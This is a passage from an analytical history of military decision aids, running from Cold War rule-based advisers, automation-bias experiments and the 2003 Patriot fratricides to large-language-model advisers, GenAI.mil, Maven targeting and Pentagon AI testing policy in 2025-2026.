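The way intelligence is collected can add to the effect. If agents abroad have a list of 20 signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in a defence ministry, and each sign turns up by chance in one week out of ten, they will see about two in an ordinary week. If they report only the signs they see, headquarters will receive about 100 alarming reports a year even when no one is preparing for war. If headquarters then doubles the length of the list, it will receive about 200, and the danger will appear to have doubled, even if the model processing the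 reports does its arithmetic correctly.

This example is invented and does not establish that VRYAN failed in this way. Two American studies, one by the CIA and one by the president's advisers, are good evidence that the KGB had such a program. But both were written from outside the program by adversaries of the Soviet Union, and they explain its purpose much better than how its operators chose the inputs. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* presents East German and Soviet files on RYAN, most of which cover the years from 1984 onwards, after the worst of the scare. It notes that historians still disagree about how dangerous the events of late 1983 were.

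The model's influence on Soviet leaders is even less certain. The CIA considered their fear genuine and linked it to real setbacks and a tougher American administration. They might have been just as frightened without the model. It seems most likely that the model expressed their existing fear as a number, which made it harder to dispute.

### Four causes of failure

These failures have four causes, and each needs a different remedy. They look much alike to the officer at the screen, because the program keeps producing ordinary-looking answers.

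| Cause | What has happened | Whether more rules help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rules | Nobody told the program about something relevant, such as a river | Yes, at a rising cost |
| An enemy who departs from doctrine | The rules describe correctly what the enemy's manuals prescribe, but he does something else | Only if somebody imagines the alternative first |
| Deception | The enemy arranges the evidence so that the program's rules fire | Not much, and an enemy who learns the rules knows what to stage |
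| Stale rules | The rules were right when somebody wrote them, and the world has changed | No, somebody has to find and replace the old ones |

Missing rules are the best documented of the four causes. They account for the absent bridges in AirLand Battle Management and the conflicting advice in the Pilot's Associate, which had rules for tactics and for the mission but too few for how the two relate.

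Rules go out of date unnoticed because they seldom record the conditions under which they hold. When the Army's six officers saw the standards for German terrain in late 1992, the Soviet Union had been gone for almost a year and American forces had recently fought in the deserts of Kuwait and Iraq. Fletcher's 1988 prototype, with its six Soviet manoeuvres, was even more outdated, since the army it described no longer existed. Nothing in either program would have alerted a user to these changes. Letting soldiers add rules, as Lockheed planned, would have helped only if someone was also responsible for removing old ones.

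There is much less evidence about enemies who depart from doctrine or deceive, which is a serious gap because these dangers worry soldiers most. The Army Research Institute did not test for either. DARPA's simulated division behaved as its scriptwriters thought a division should. The case against rule-based advisers here rests mainly on how the programs worked, as in the example of the attack staged in the north. That reasoning is sound, but it does not show how often a real adviser would have been fooled.

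The KGB's model fits none of the four neatly. If its inputs were slanted, the effect would have resembled deception, though self-inflicted.

### Whether a staff would have done better

Defenders of these programs can reply that a staff which follows doctrine fails in the same cases. In 1940 the French high command held the settled view that the Ardennes forest was too difficult for a rapid armoured advance, and defended it lightly. The main German attack came through the forest. If the manual is wrong, a program that applies it faithfully is no worse than a staff that does the same, and it is much faster.

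The reply is strong for deception and for an enemy who departs from doctrine, because both exploit what trained people expect. It would be unfair to condemn a program for accepting a false display that was good enough to convince a general. The reply is much weaker for missing and stale rules. The Army's six officers needed no more than two hours with a description of the route-finder to see that it ignored rivers and assumed a German setting. An officer planning by hand would hardly have sent a brigade across a river without asking about bridges, whether or not the manual mentioned them.

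Staffs also depart from the manual when it suits them. One of the six observed that in practice the operations officer decides the area of operations and "doesn't follow the rote procedure" that the program copied. This freedom gives a staff a chance, which the program did not have, to notice that a case is unusual. Staffs do not always use this freedom well, as the French staff showed in 1940.

Two headquarters running the same program on the same data will make the same mistake at the same time, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation. This is less likely with a shared manual, because two staffs will read it differently and make different mistakes, so one may catch what the other misses.

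A fair test would have given a staff and a program the same unexpected situation and compared their responses. DARPA's bridge problems came closest, since human experts supplied the standard answers and the programs sometimes improved on them. But in every problem, the enemy's engineers followed American manuals.

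## Experiments on automation bias and the Patriot losses, 1994 to 2005

In the early 1990s, Layton, Smith and McCoy tested how a computer's suggestion changes what people look at and what they choose. In the test, described in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), 30 airline pilots had to reroute flights around storms, some with a suggestion and some without, and on one flight the suggestion was poor. The Army's planning aids never went through this kind of test.

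Designers often answer worries about brittleness by saying that a person reviews the system's advice. Experiments in the 1990s measured how well people review such advice, and Patriot missile crews had to do it in combat in 2003.

### Thirty pilots and a poor route

The pilots came from eight airlines and had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Layton and colleagues divided them into three groups of ten, each with a different version of the planning program:

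- The sketching group drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, times and altitudes.
- The on-request group could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic group had all of this, and the computer showed them a new route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it first suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. The gap might have closed, since summer storms in Texas can grow quickly. One pilot in the sketching group chose this route, compared with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group.

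With only ten pilots in a group, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance. The pilots' actions and comments are better evidence. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, a higher number than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the suggestion blindly. But several of them drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast towards the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the computer's route and questioned it less closely. One said afterwards he would have preferred the western route to the one he chose.

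A flight from Portland to the Chicago area shows more clearly how a suggestion changes what people notice. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get suggestions, 18 took the computer's route, which passed close to the storm. Of the 10 in the sketching group, only two chose that route and six stayed farther north, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Because the sketching group drew the route leg by leg, they had zoomed in on the point where they had to decide how close to pass, and they considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a map of the whole country and saw a route that cleared the storm.

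Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow explanation. The program saved pilots the work of drawing the route, and that work had made the sketching group think about the uncertainty.

Taking the suggestions away would have prevented some errors but caused others, because pilots who worked without them made different mistakes. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, four of the sketching group went south into headwinds, using about 3 per cent more fuel and taking eight minutes longer than if they had gone north. Three of the group had never looked at the winds. On the way to San Antonio, another sketching pilot went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required.

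### Four ways to misuse an aid

Automation bias produces errors of commission and omission. Researchers also use the terms complacency and disuse, which people often confuse with it. A missile crew could fall into any of the four:

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Following wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it | The computer labels a friendly aircraft a missile, and the crew fires without noticing that it is too slow |
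| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not report it | The computer gives no alert, and nobody acts on a missile that is visible on the radar |
| Complacency | Checking a machine too little because it usually works | The crew stops comparing the computer's labels with speeds and altitudes |
| Disuse | Neglecting an aid that would have helped | After many false alarms, the crew switches off the alert |

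Complacency is a habit that does no harm until the machine fails. Disuse is the opposite fault. The men aboard the *Vincennes* who had the correct altitude on their consoles but believed their shouting colleagues came closer to disuse than to automation bias. A remedy for one fault can cause the other, since a crew constantly told about a machine's failures may stop using it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly scenarios that allowed both kinds of error. The pilots' experience did not prevent these errors. When they described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but had not been there. A crew's statement that it checked the evidence is therefore weak proof that it did.

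### Students with an aid that was usually right

People also miss things when they have no computer to help them, so these errors might have had nothing to do with automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this possibility in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research.

Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of the students had an aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them which button to press. There were 100 events in about an hour of flying. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always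 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). This is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

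Over the whole experiment, though, the students with the aid did better:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The score of 11.8 out of 12 makes the unaided students look more alert than they were. On the six unannounced events, the researchers counted any response as noticing the event, even if the student pressed the wrong button. They applied the same rule to both groups, so the comparison is still fair.

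The students took part for course credit, and their mistakes endangered no one, so their error rates don't predict those in a headquarters or a missile battery. The effect probably runs in the same direction there, because professional pilots made the same kinds of error.

### What reduced the errors

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 other students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each.

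A second crew member made no significant difference to either. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch for events, but also had a sheet of two-digit multiplications to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more. But officers in a real command post have other work too, so the result suggests that a second busy person is not a reliable check.

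Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction had no effect, and telling crews during training that they must verify each instruction did not reliably help. Only one kind of training worked, in which the researchers explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described both kinds of error, and told the crews how to avoid them. These crews made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and they made as many omission errors as anyone else. A likely reason is that an instruction prompts people to check it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid does not report.

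Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the results, so it does not show that feeling accountable causes people to check. Careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

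The most encouraging results came when people saw both sources together and were told how reliable each one was. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which source to follow 18 times, and each time Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Two other groups, one imagining a car with engine trouble and the other an overheating nuclear reactor, also showed no overall preference for the computer.

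Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions because they fail to look at the other evidence, not because they see it and dismiss it. If so, a better display should help. This is plausible, but the test removed most of the difficulty of a real console, where people have to find the evidence themselves and nobody tells them the odds. They may also look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. The average also hides differences between the students, who fell into two clusters in the airliner scenario, one leaning towards the gauges and the other towards the computer.

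The reactor scenario showed a separate bias towards action. Half the students read that the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong, and the other half read the reverse. Both groups tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially when failing to act might release radiation. A warning of an incoming missile is also a call to act, and wrongly ignoring it could be disastrous. An air-defence crew might therefore obey a false alarm even without any special trust in computers.

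### When relying on the aid is reasonable

Calling all of this a bias may be unfair, because nobody can check everything, and someone who follows an aid that is right 94 per cent of the time will usually be right. The flight-simulator results partly support this objection. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the ordinary events right than unaided students did, but about six fewer of the events on which the aid failed. If all mistakes are equally serious, they were better off with the aid, even though they relied on it too much.

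But mistakes are seldom equally serious. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if the mistakes people make when it fails are more than about 1.8 times as serious as ordinary ones. Shooting down a friendly aircraft easily passes this threshold when the ordinary mistake is a slow response to a routine event.

The students would have done better to treat each announcement as a reminder to glance at the gauge than to trust the aid or do without it. This would have taken some attention away from the joystick, but the students who relied on the aid were not significantly better at following the target, so there is little sign that they made good use of the attention they saved. They relied on the aid even though all of them knew that the gauges were never wrong, and they estimated that about 18 per cent of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6 per cent.

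That is the best evidence that their reliance was not wholly reasonable. But students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, so their trust did respond to what they believed about the aid, though not enough.

To tell bias from reasonable reliance, an investigator needs to know whether the person had better evidence within reach and time to use it. It also helps to know whether people check more often when the aid becomes less reliable or the stakes rise. The fact that somebody followed wrong advice does not show either of these things. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe what went wrong and lead to remedies that don't work. Training and new procedures are popular responses, but they do not address every cause. For example, training would not have helped pilots much if the problem was that the flight-planning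 program gave them no reason to zoom in on the storm.

An aid's reliability also depends on where people use it. Suppose a missile-defence computer correctly labels nearly every missile but also labels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. In an exercise with 100 missiles and 100 aircraft, a "missile" label will almost never be wrong. In a war with 10 missiles and 20,000 aircraft flights, the computer will apply the label to about 10 missiles and 20 aircraft, so two out of three "missile" labels will be false. A crew that reasonably learnt to trust the label in the exercise would therefore be wrong to trust it in the war.

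In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the research on automation bias to urgent military decisions. She argued that high levels of automation were unwise for such decisions, because no aid would be perfectly reliable in such complicated and changing conditions. In her later article *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, she accepted that full automation is often best for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely. Missile defence is hard to place in either category. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path and leaves very little time for debate, but the same radar may also be tracking many friendly aircraft.

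### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at its radar, but nobody died. This incident is not evidence about whether Patriot crews trusted their computers too much.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March with two men aboard. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming towards them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The equipment to link the battery to the wider air picture had not yet arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to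 fire. On 2 April, Patriot classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), the Board attributed the losses to a chance combination of human and technical failures, not to the crews alone. The Board found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army had preferred the automatic mode because it was faster.

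In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but the crew must fire. The Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default and warned that crews would have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. That default was reasonable for a heavy missile attack but poor for a campaign in which most of what the radar detected was friendly.

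John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, studied the crews after the war. Kahn and colleagues quote him accusing them of "an unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" and saying that they had in effect given up control to the machine. Critics blamed air-defence training, which relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged trust, although critics had long disputed how many missiles it had hit.

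According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of the incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft. This is the most important fact about the losses for anyone designing an adviser, because that person could have refused.

It is harder to say whether the crews showed automation bias in the strict sense. In principle, they could make their own judgement from an aircraft's position, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions, as they would have done in Patriot's manual mode. But the crew that fired on the Tornado had much less reliable evidence than a student with a perfect gauge on the screen. The Tornado gave no transponder reply, so the crew's one quick check seemed to confirm the computer's mistake. The battery also lacked its data link, which would have been the best source of contrary evidence.

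Hawley's criticism probably describes the crews' general attitude well. In the Tornado's case, however, much of the trouble came from decisions about classification criteria, equipment and training that others had made before the aircraft appeared. A more suspicious crew might have waited, but they would have had little besides suspicion to justify it, and they would have believed a missile was coming straight at them.

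### Similar automation in two services

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how an organisation can change the way people rely on a machine. The two systems have similar capabilities. Both can identify a radar contact by rules, alert the crew to a threat, and fire without human action, and both also let people identify contacts themselves.

The services used these abilities differently. The Army expected crews to fight in automatic mode and trained them to react quickly. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each air contact, and they could do so by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for reading transponders might be faulty and told crews to send as many friendly aircraft as possible to look at any contact that did not answer correctly.

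These arrangements quite plausibly affect how much people trust the machine, and Army guidance supports this for Patriot. The comparison is weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because it relies on a few accidents in different wars. Patriot crews also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, against which a long discussion among several people would have been useless. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, so it is not evidence of how the Navy had trained that crew. Kahn and colleagues also overstate the case when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Aegis had recorded a climb and a civil transponder code, and the crew had to work out what they meant.

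Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. Navy crews could ignore good data, and Army crews could approve a bad classification. The Navy's distrust of its instruments did not necessarily make crews slower to shoot. The manual also required crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct transponder reply did not come. With a minute to decide, a crew following that rule would have treated the silent Tornado as hostile too.

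## Large models enter headquarters, 2023 to 2026

When Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army was already working on a much more ambitious network for its commanders. Future Combat Systems, which the Army had proposed in the late 1990s, would link manned and unmanned vehicles by radio so that a force could "see first, understand first, act first". As Reynolds recounts in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (2022), a 2012 RAND assessment largely judged the programme a failure, partly because its timetable was too aggressive and its goals kept shifting. Its software also struggled to merge data from different sources into one picture of the battlefield.

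The Pentagon later turned to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. In its 2022 strategy for the effort, the Pentagon promised to help forces "sense, make sense, and act". Reynolds finds the same hope in a 1969 speech by General William Westmoreland and in DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, and the promises are very similar. But most of the early work went into cloud computing and data sharing. This was less exciting than automated advice and probably more useful, because an adviser can query only the databases that somebody has connected.

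Reynolds wrote in July 2022, a few months before chatbots built on large language models reached the public. The main obstacle to the Army War College's corps planner had been the need to write thousands of rules by hand. Large language models removed that obstacle because they can discuss a corps attack without anyone having written a rule about one.

### How a large-model adviser works

A large-model adviser is a decision aid built on a large language model, usually with access to documents, data and other software.

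The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a computer feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next "token" (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold much information about language and the world, including much of what soldiers have published about war, but nobody can point to the weight that holds a particular fact. The developers then train the model on graded answers so that it follows instructions, works through problems in steps and refuses certain requests.

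The model produces an answer by calculating a probability for every possible next word, selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Suppose a draft estimate ends "the main attack will come in the", and the model gives "north" a probability of 0.7. That is the probability that "north" is the next word in a text of this kind, not the probability that the attack will come in the north. The certainty factors in older advisers were not forecasts either, but an officer could trace them to particular rules.

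A model's training does not include an order written this morning, so most advisers also retrieve documents. Software cuts manuals, orders and reports into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. It converts the officer's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and gives them to the model along with the question. "Can tanks cross at the mill?" may therefore bring up a passage about the load limits of bridges, even though the two share almost no words. The old and new editions of a manual also get almost identical lists, so the software may retrieve the wrong one.

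The adviser can also use other software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a call to a mapping program, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result as text. If developers rebuilt FRESH today, a model could take the question about replacing the *Worden*, query the equipment records for cruisers with the same radar, and use a separate program to calculate the fuel, since that program's arithmetic would be more reliable than the model's. The answer could still be wrong if the model relied on FRESH's faulty equipment records.

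An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop. It receives a goal, then proposes a step, uses a tool and reads the result, repeating this until it has a finished product. One agent might draft a course of action while another plays the enemy and a third checks the supplies. The Pilot's Associate also divided its work among cooperating programs. Its designers had to build the links between those programs in advance, whereas agents can exchange ordinary text.

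| Job | Rule-based adviser | Large-model adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Holding knowledge | Rules that engineers wrote after interviews | Weights set in training, plus stored documents |
| Taking in a situation | Reports in a fixed format | Ordinary text, and often images |
| Reaching a conclusion | An engine fires the rules whose conditions hold | The model writes an answer word by word |
| Using outside data | Queries that programmers wrote in advance | Queries that the model writes as it goes |
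| Meeting a case that nobody foresaw | No rule fires | The model usually writes an answer anyway |
| Correcting a mistake | Change the rule | Change the documents or instructions, or retrain the model |
| Keeping a record | The rule trace | A log of documents and queries, plus the model's own explanation |

The log is the nearest thing to a rule trace. It accurately records which passages and data the model received, so an officer can check whether the model used the current manual. The officer cannot learn from the log why the model drew a particular conclusion from that material.

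### Office work on GenAI.mil

Most military use of large models is office work. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that about 80,000 people in the Department of Defense were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, mostly through models the department had built or adapted itself. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini.

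GenAI.mil gained users quickly. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million users in June 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million two weeks later. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal, and he estimated that half a million used generative AI almost every day.

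Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures cannot both be right, because a portal's total number of users cannot be smaller than its number of users in one week. Mazol was probably repeating the July total. Some other figures are even less precise. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the portal in February as "used by" 3 million people, which is the size of the whole workforce.

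ChatGPT and xAI's Grok went live on the portal on 31 August. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, says that the department intends ChatGPT for unclassified work with many documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling out travel forms. Officials have also boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress. An error in a travel form does little harm and somebody will usually notice it, so wide use for such work does not show that the same models are ready to advise a commander.

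Users had also built 100,000 agents on the portal by April 2026. Somebody must find and retire the agents that rely on outdated regulations, as with the rules that soldiers were to add to AirLand Battle Management. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents.

### Drafting plans

Announcements of planning agents are easier to find than evidence of their use. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose the company Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project meant to give planners at the Indo-Pacific and European Commands agents that could help draft plans and test them in simulations. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 added a project called Agent Network, which covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A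 kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) Neither announcement is evidence that a commander has fought a campaign with a plan that an agent drafted.

*AI is about to reshape command structures*, a Defense One article by a scholar and Army reserve officer, reports that in trials at Marine Corps University even basic language models sped up staff work and suggested new options. A team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, then compared several ways of organising a staff with AI agents in three scenarios of a Chinese campaign against Taiwan (a blockade, missile strikes and a landing). In each scenario, the best arrangement had people and agents revise the plan continuously and offer the commander a changing set of options. These results are encouraging, but the article gives no scores and does not explain how the team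 judged the plans.

The same author argues that agents that planned only as well as officers do would be valuable if they allowed command posts to shrink. Headquarters have grown so large that an enemy can find them by their radio emissions and hit them with artillery, as Ukraine did to Russian command posts.

Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. NATO bought a version of the American Maven system in March 2025 for the headquarters that commands its operations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's openly available Llama model into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions. That was a research project, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters use.

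### Nominating targets in the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data and intelligence from many sources and helps staffs find, rank and assign targets. Its user numbers doubled during the 2026 war with Iran, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol, whom Harper (2026) quotes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

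Anthropic's model Claude worked inside Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing the *Washington Post*, says that Central Command used the two together to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. Stanley credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

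This is the most serious known use of a large-model adviser, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Commands prepare target lists long before a war, so Claude may have spent much of that first day sorting and ranking known sites. Kane and Chaudhry describe the 13,000 as strikes, while Stanley calls them targets, and a force may strike one target several times. Neither total separates Claude's contribution from that of Maven's other software. A count of strikes also does not show how many were mistakes, which became an urgent question after the strike on a school in Minab.

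RAND's TATR ranked airfield targets by a measure that an officer could inspect and change. A language model can rank a much wider range of targets from much messier information, but its ranking does not necessarily follow any single measure that an officer could examine.

### Thirty days to install a new model

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy, in which the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, set out to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy tells the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also:

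- creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers";
- bases future funding for AI projects mainly on how much people use them and on their effect on missions;
- sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and Agent Network, each with a first demonstration due within six months.

The strategy explains its priorities by stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. This judgement is reasonable for a program that drafts letters but much harder to defend for one that nominates targets, and the strategy applies the 30-day goal to both.

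The six-month deadline for the demonstrations passed in July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed it and had said nothing about the projects' status. The strategy had the project leaders report to two senior officials, not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a demonstration never happened or was just not announced. GenAI.mil, at least, was plainly working by then. The doubt is mostly about the projects for fighting and intelligence, for which no comparable figures are public.

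On 5 June, President Trump issued a broader directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

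The memorandum puts more emphasis on testing than these descriptions suggest. It requires AI systems to be robust, the opposite of brittle, and defines this as maintaining performance even "outside intended operating conditions". It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods, and it calls for a test range for national-security uses of AI.

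Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, provides no money for it, and requires new models within a month. They are partly right. The memorandum requires particular officials to write the testing methods, and the 30-day figure comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum. But the test range depends on money from Congress, and the memorandum does not specify who must test a given model before a staff uses it.

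### Testing a model that keeps changing

The officers who examined AirLand Battle Management's route-finder could see that it steered for the midpoint of every gap, and a programmer could have changed that rule. Nobody can read a large model's weights this way. Testers have to give the model many tasks and judge the answers, and they learn little about tasks unlike the ones they chose.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the traditional approach of testing a system once and using it for years no longer works, because generative models "change constantly". Strictly, a trained model's weights stay fixed until somebody alters them, but the service around it changes as vendors install new versions and adjust instructions or filters, and as staffs add documents and connect new databases. Any of these changes can alter the advice an officer gets from the same question.

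A better model still needs testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a staff keeps 500 planning questions with agreed answers, and the old model gets 450 right while the new one gets 470. The new model may have corrected 40 old errors but made 20 new ones, perhaps all about river crossings. Officers who had learnt to trust the adviser on rivers would then be worse off, and they could not tell this from the total score.

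Testers' workload is also growing. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each company released a new model every three months, testers would face 32 a year, or one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry say the department has not expanded its evaluation staff or facilities to match.

Existing approvals do not fill this gap. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the portal after months of security testing. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) explains that its accreditation is a cloud-security standard for sensitive unclassified information. This is a sensible check on whether the service protects data, but a model can pass it and still give bad advice about where to cross a river. Even these checks took time,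 with almost seven months between OpenAI's announcement and the launch, although adding a new vendor takes more work than updating an existing vendor's model.

Results go out of date as well. To show that models are unreliable, Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from the spring of 2025, and developers have since replaced the models it covered, so the figures are a poor guide to the models that staffs were using in late 2026. They also come from general questions that models answered without reference material, not from a staff's questions to a model supplied with the right manual.

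FRESH handled updates better. Its developers also delivered them frequently, but officers tried each one in the Pearl Harbor test bed. A staff could do the same with a new model by running it beside the old one on live data for a few weeks and comparing their advice.

The builders of rule-based advisers expected faster computers to solve their problems, but ran out of experts' time instead. Upkeep is now limited by computing power, which Stanley and Mazol both say the Pentagon lacks. Mazol added that the department needs its own secure data centres because it cannot use commercial ones to train a model on classified data. Stanley wants staffs to choose models of the right size for each job, which would save computing capacity but increase the number of models that need testing.

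### The case for speed

The argument for moving quickly is stronger than slogans such as Hegseth's "Speed wins; speed dominates", which appears in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The reasoning in his strategy is that models improve so fast that a staff using last year's version gives up an advantage any member of the public can buy. If China equips its staffs sooner, American caution will not have made anyone safer. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach.

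The older history gives this view some support. Outdated rules were a cause of bad advice, and FRESH improved because officers used it and complained. The new strategy calls for this kind of learning, with user feedback "within days not years". Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the policy, consider the removal of old barriers long overdue.

But much of this supports frequent updates and early trials, not less testing. Routine users can report that a model formats an order badly, but they are unlikely to discover how it responds to a deception plan, because they may never encounter one before a war. Kane and Chaudhry add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose faults nobody has identified, and then work around it.

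Funding projects according to use creates another difficulty, because user counts, though easy to collect, are hard to interpret. Daily use of FRESH, for instance, revealed little about whether the Pacific Fleet was making better decisions. The strategy also calls for measures of effect on missions, which would be far more valuable, but in public officials mostly quote counts of users, agents and strikes.

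### Who controls the model

The Navy depended on Texas Instruments to repair and improve FRESH, but an installed version would have kept applying the same rules without further work from the company, and a new contractor could have read those rules. Few companies can train a leading language model, and a customer cannot rewrite one by hand. The vendor decides in training which requests the model refuses, and may also limit its use by contract.

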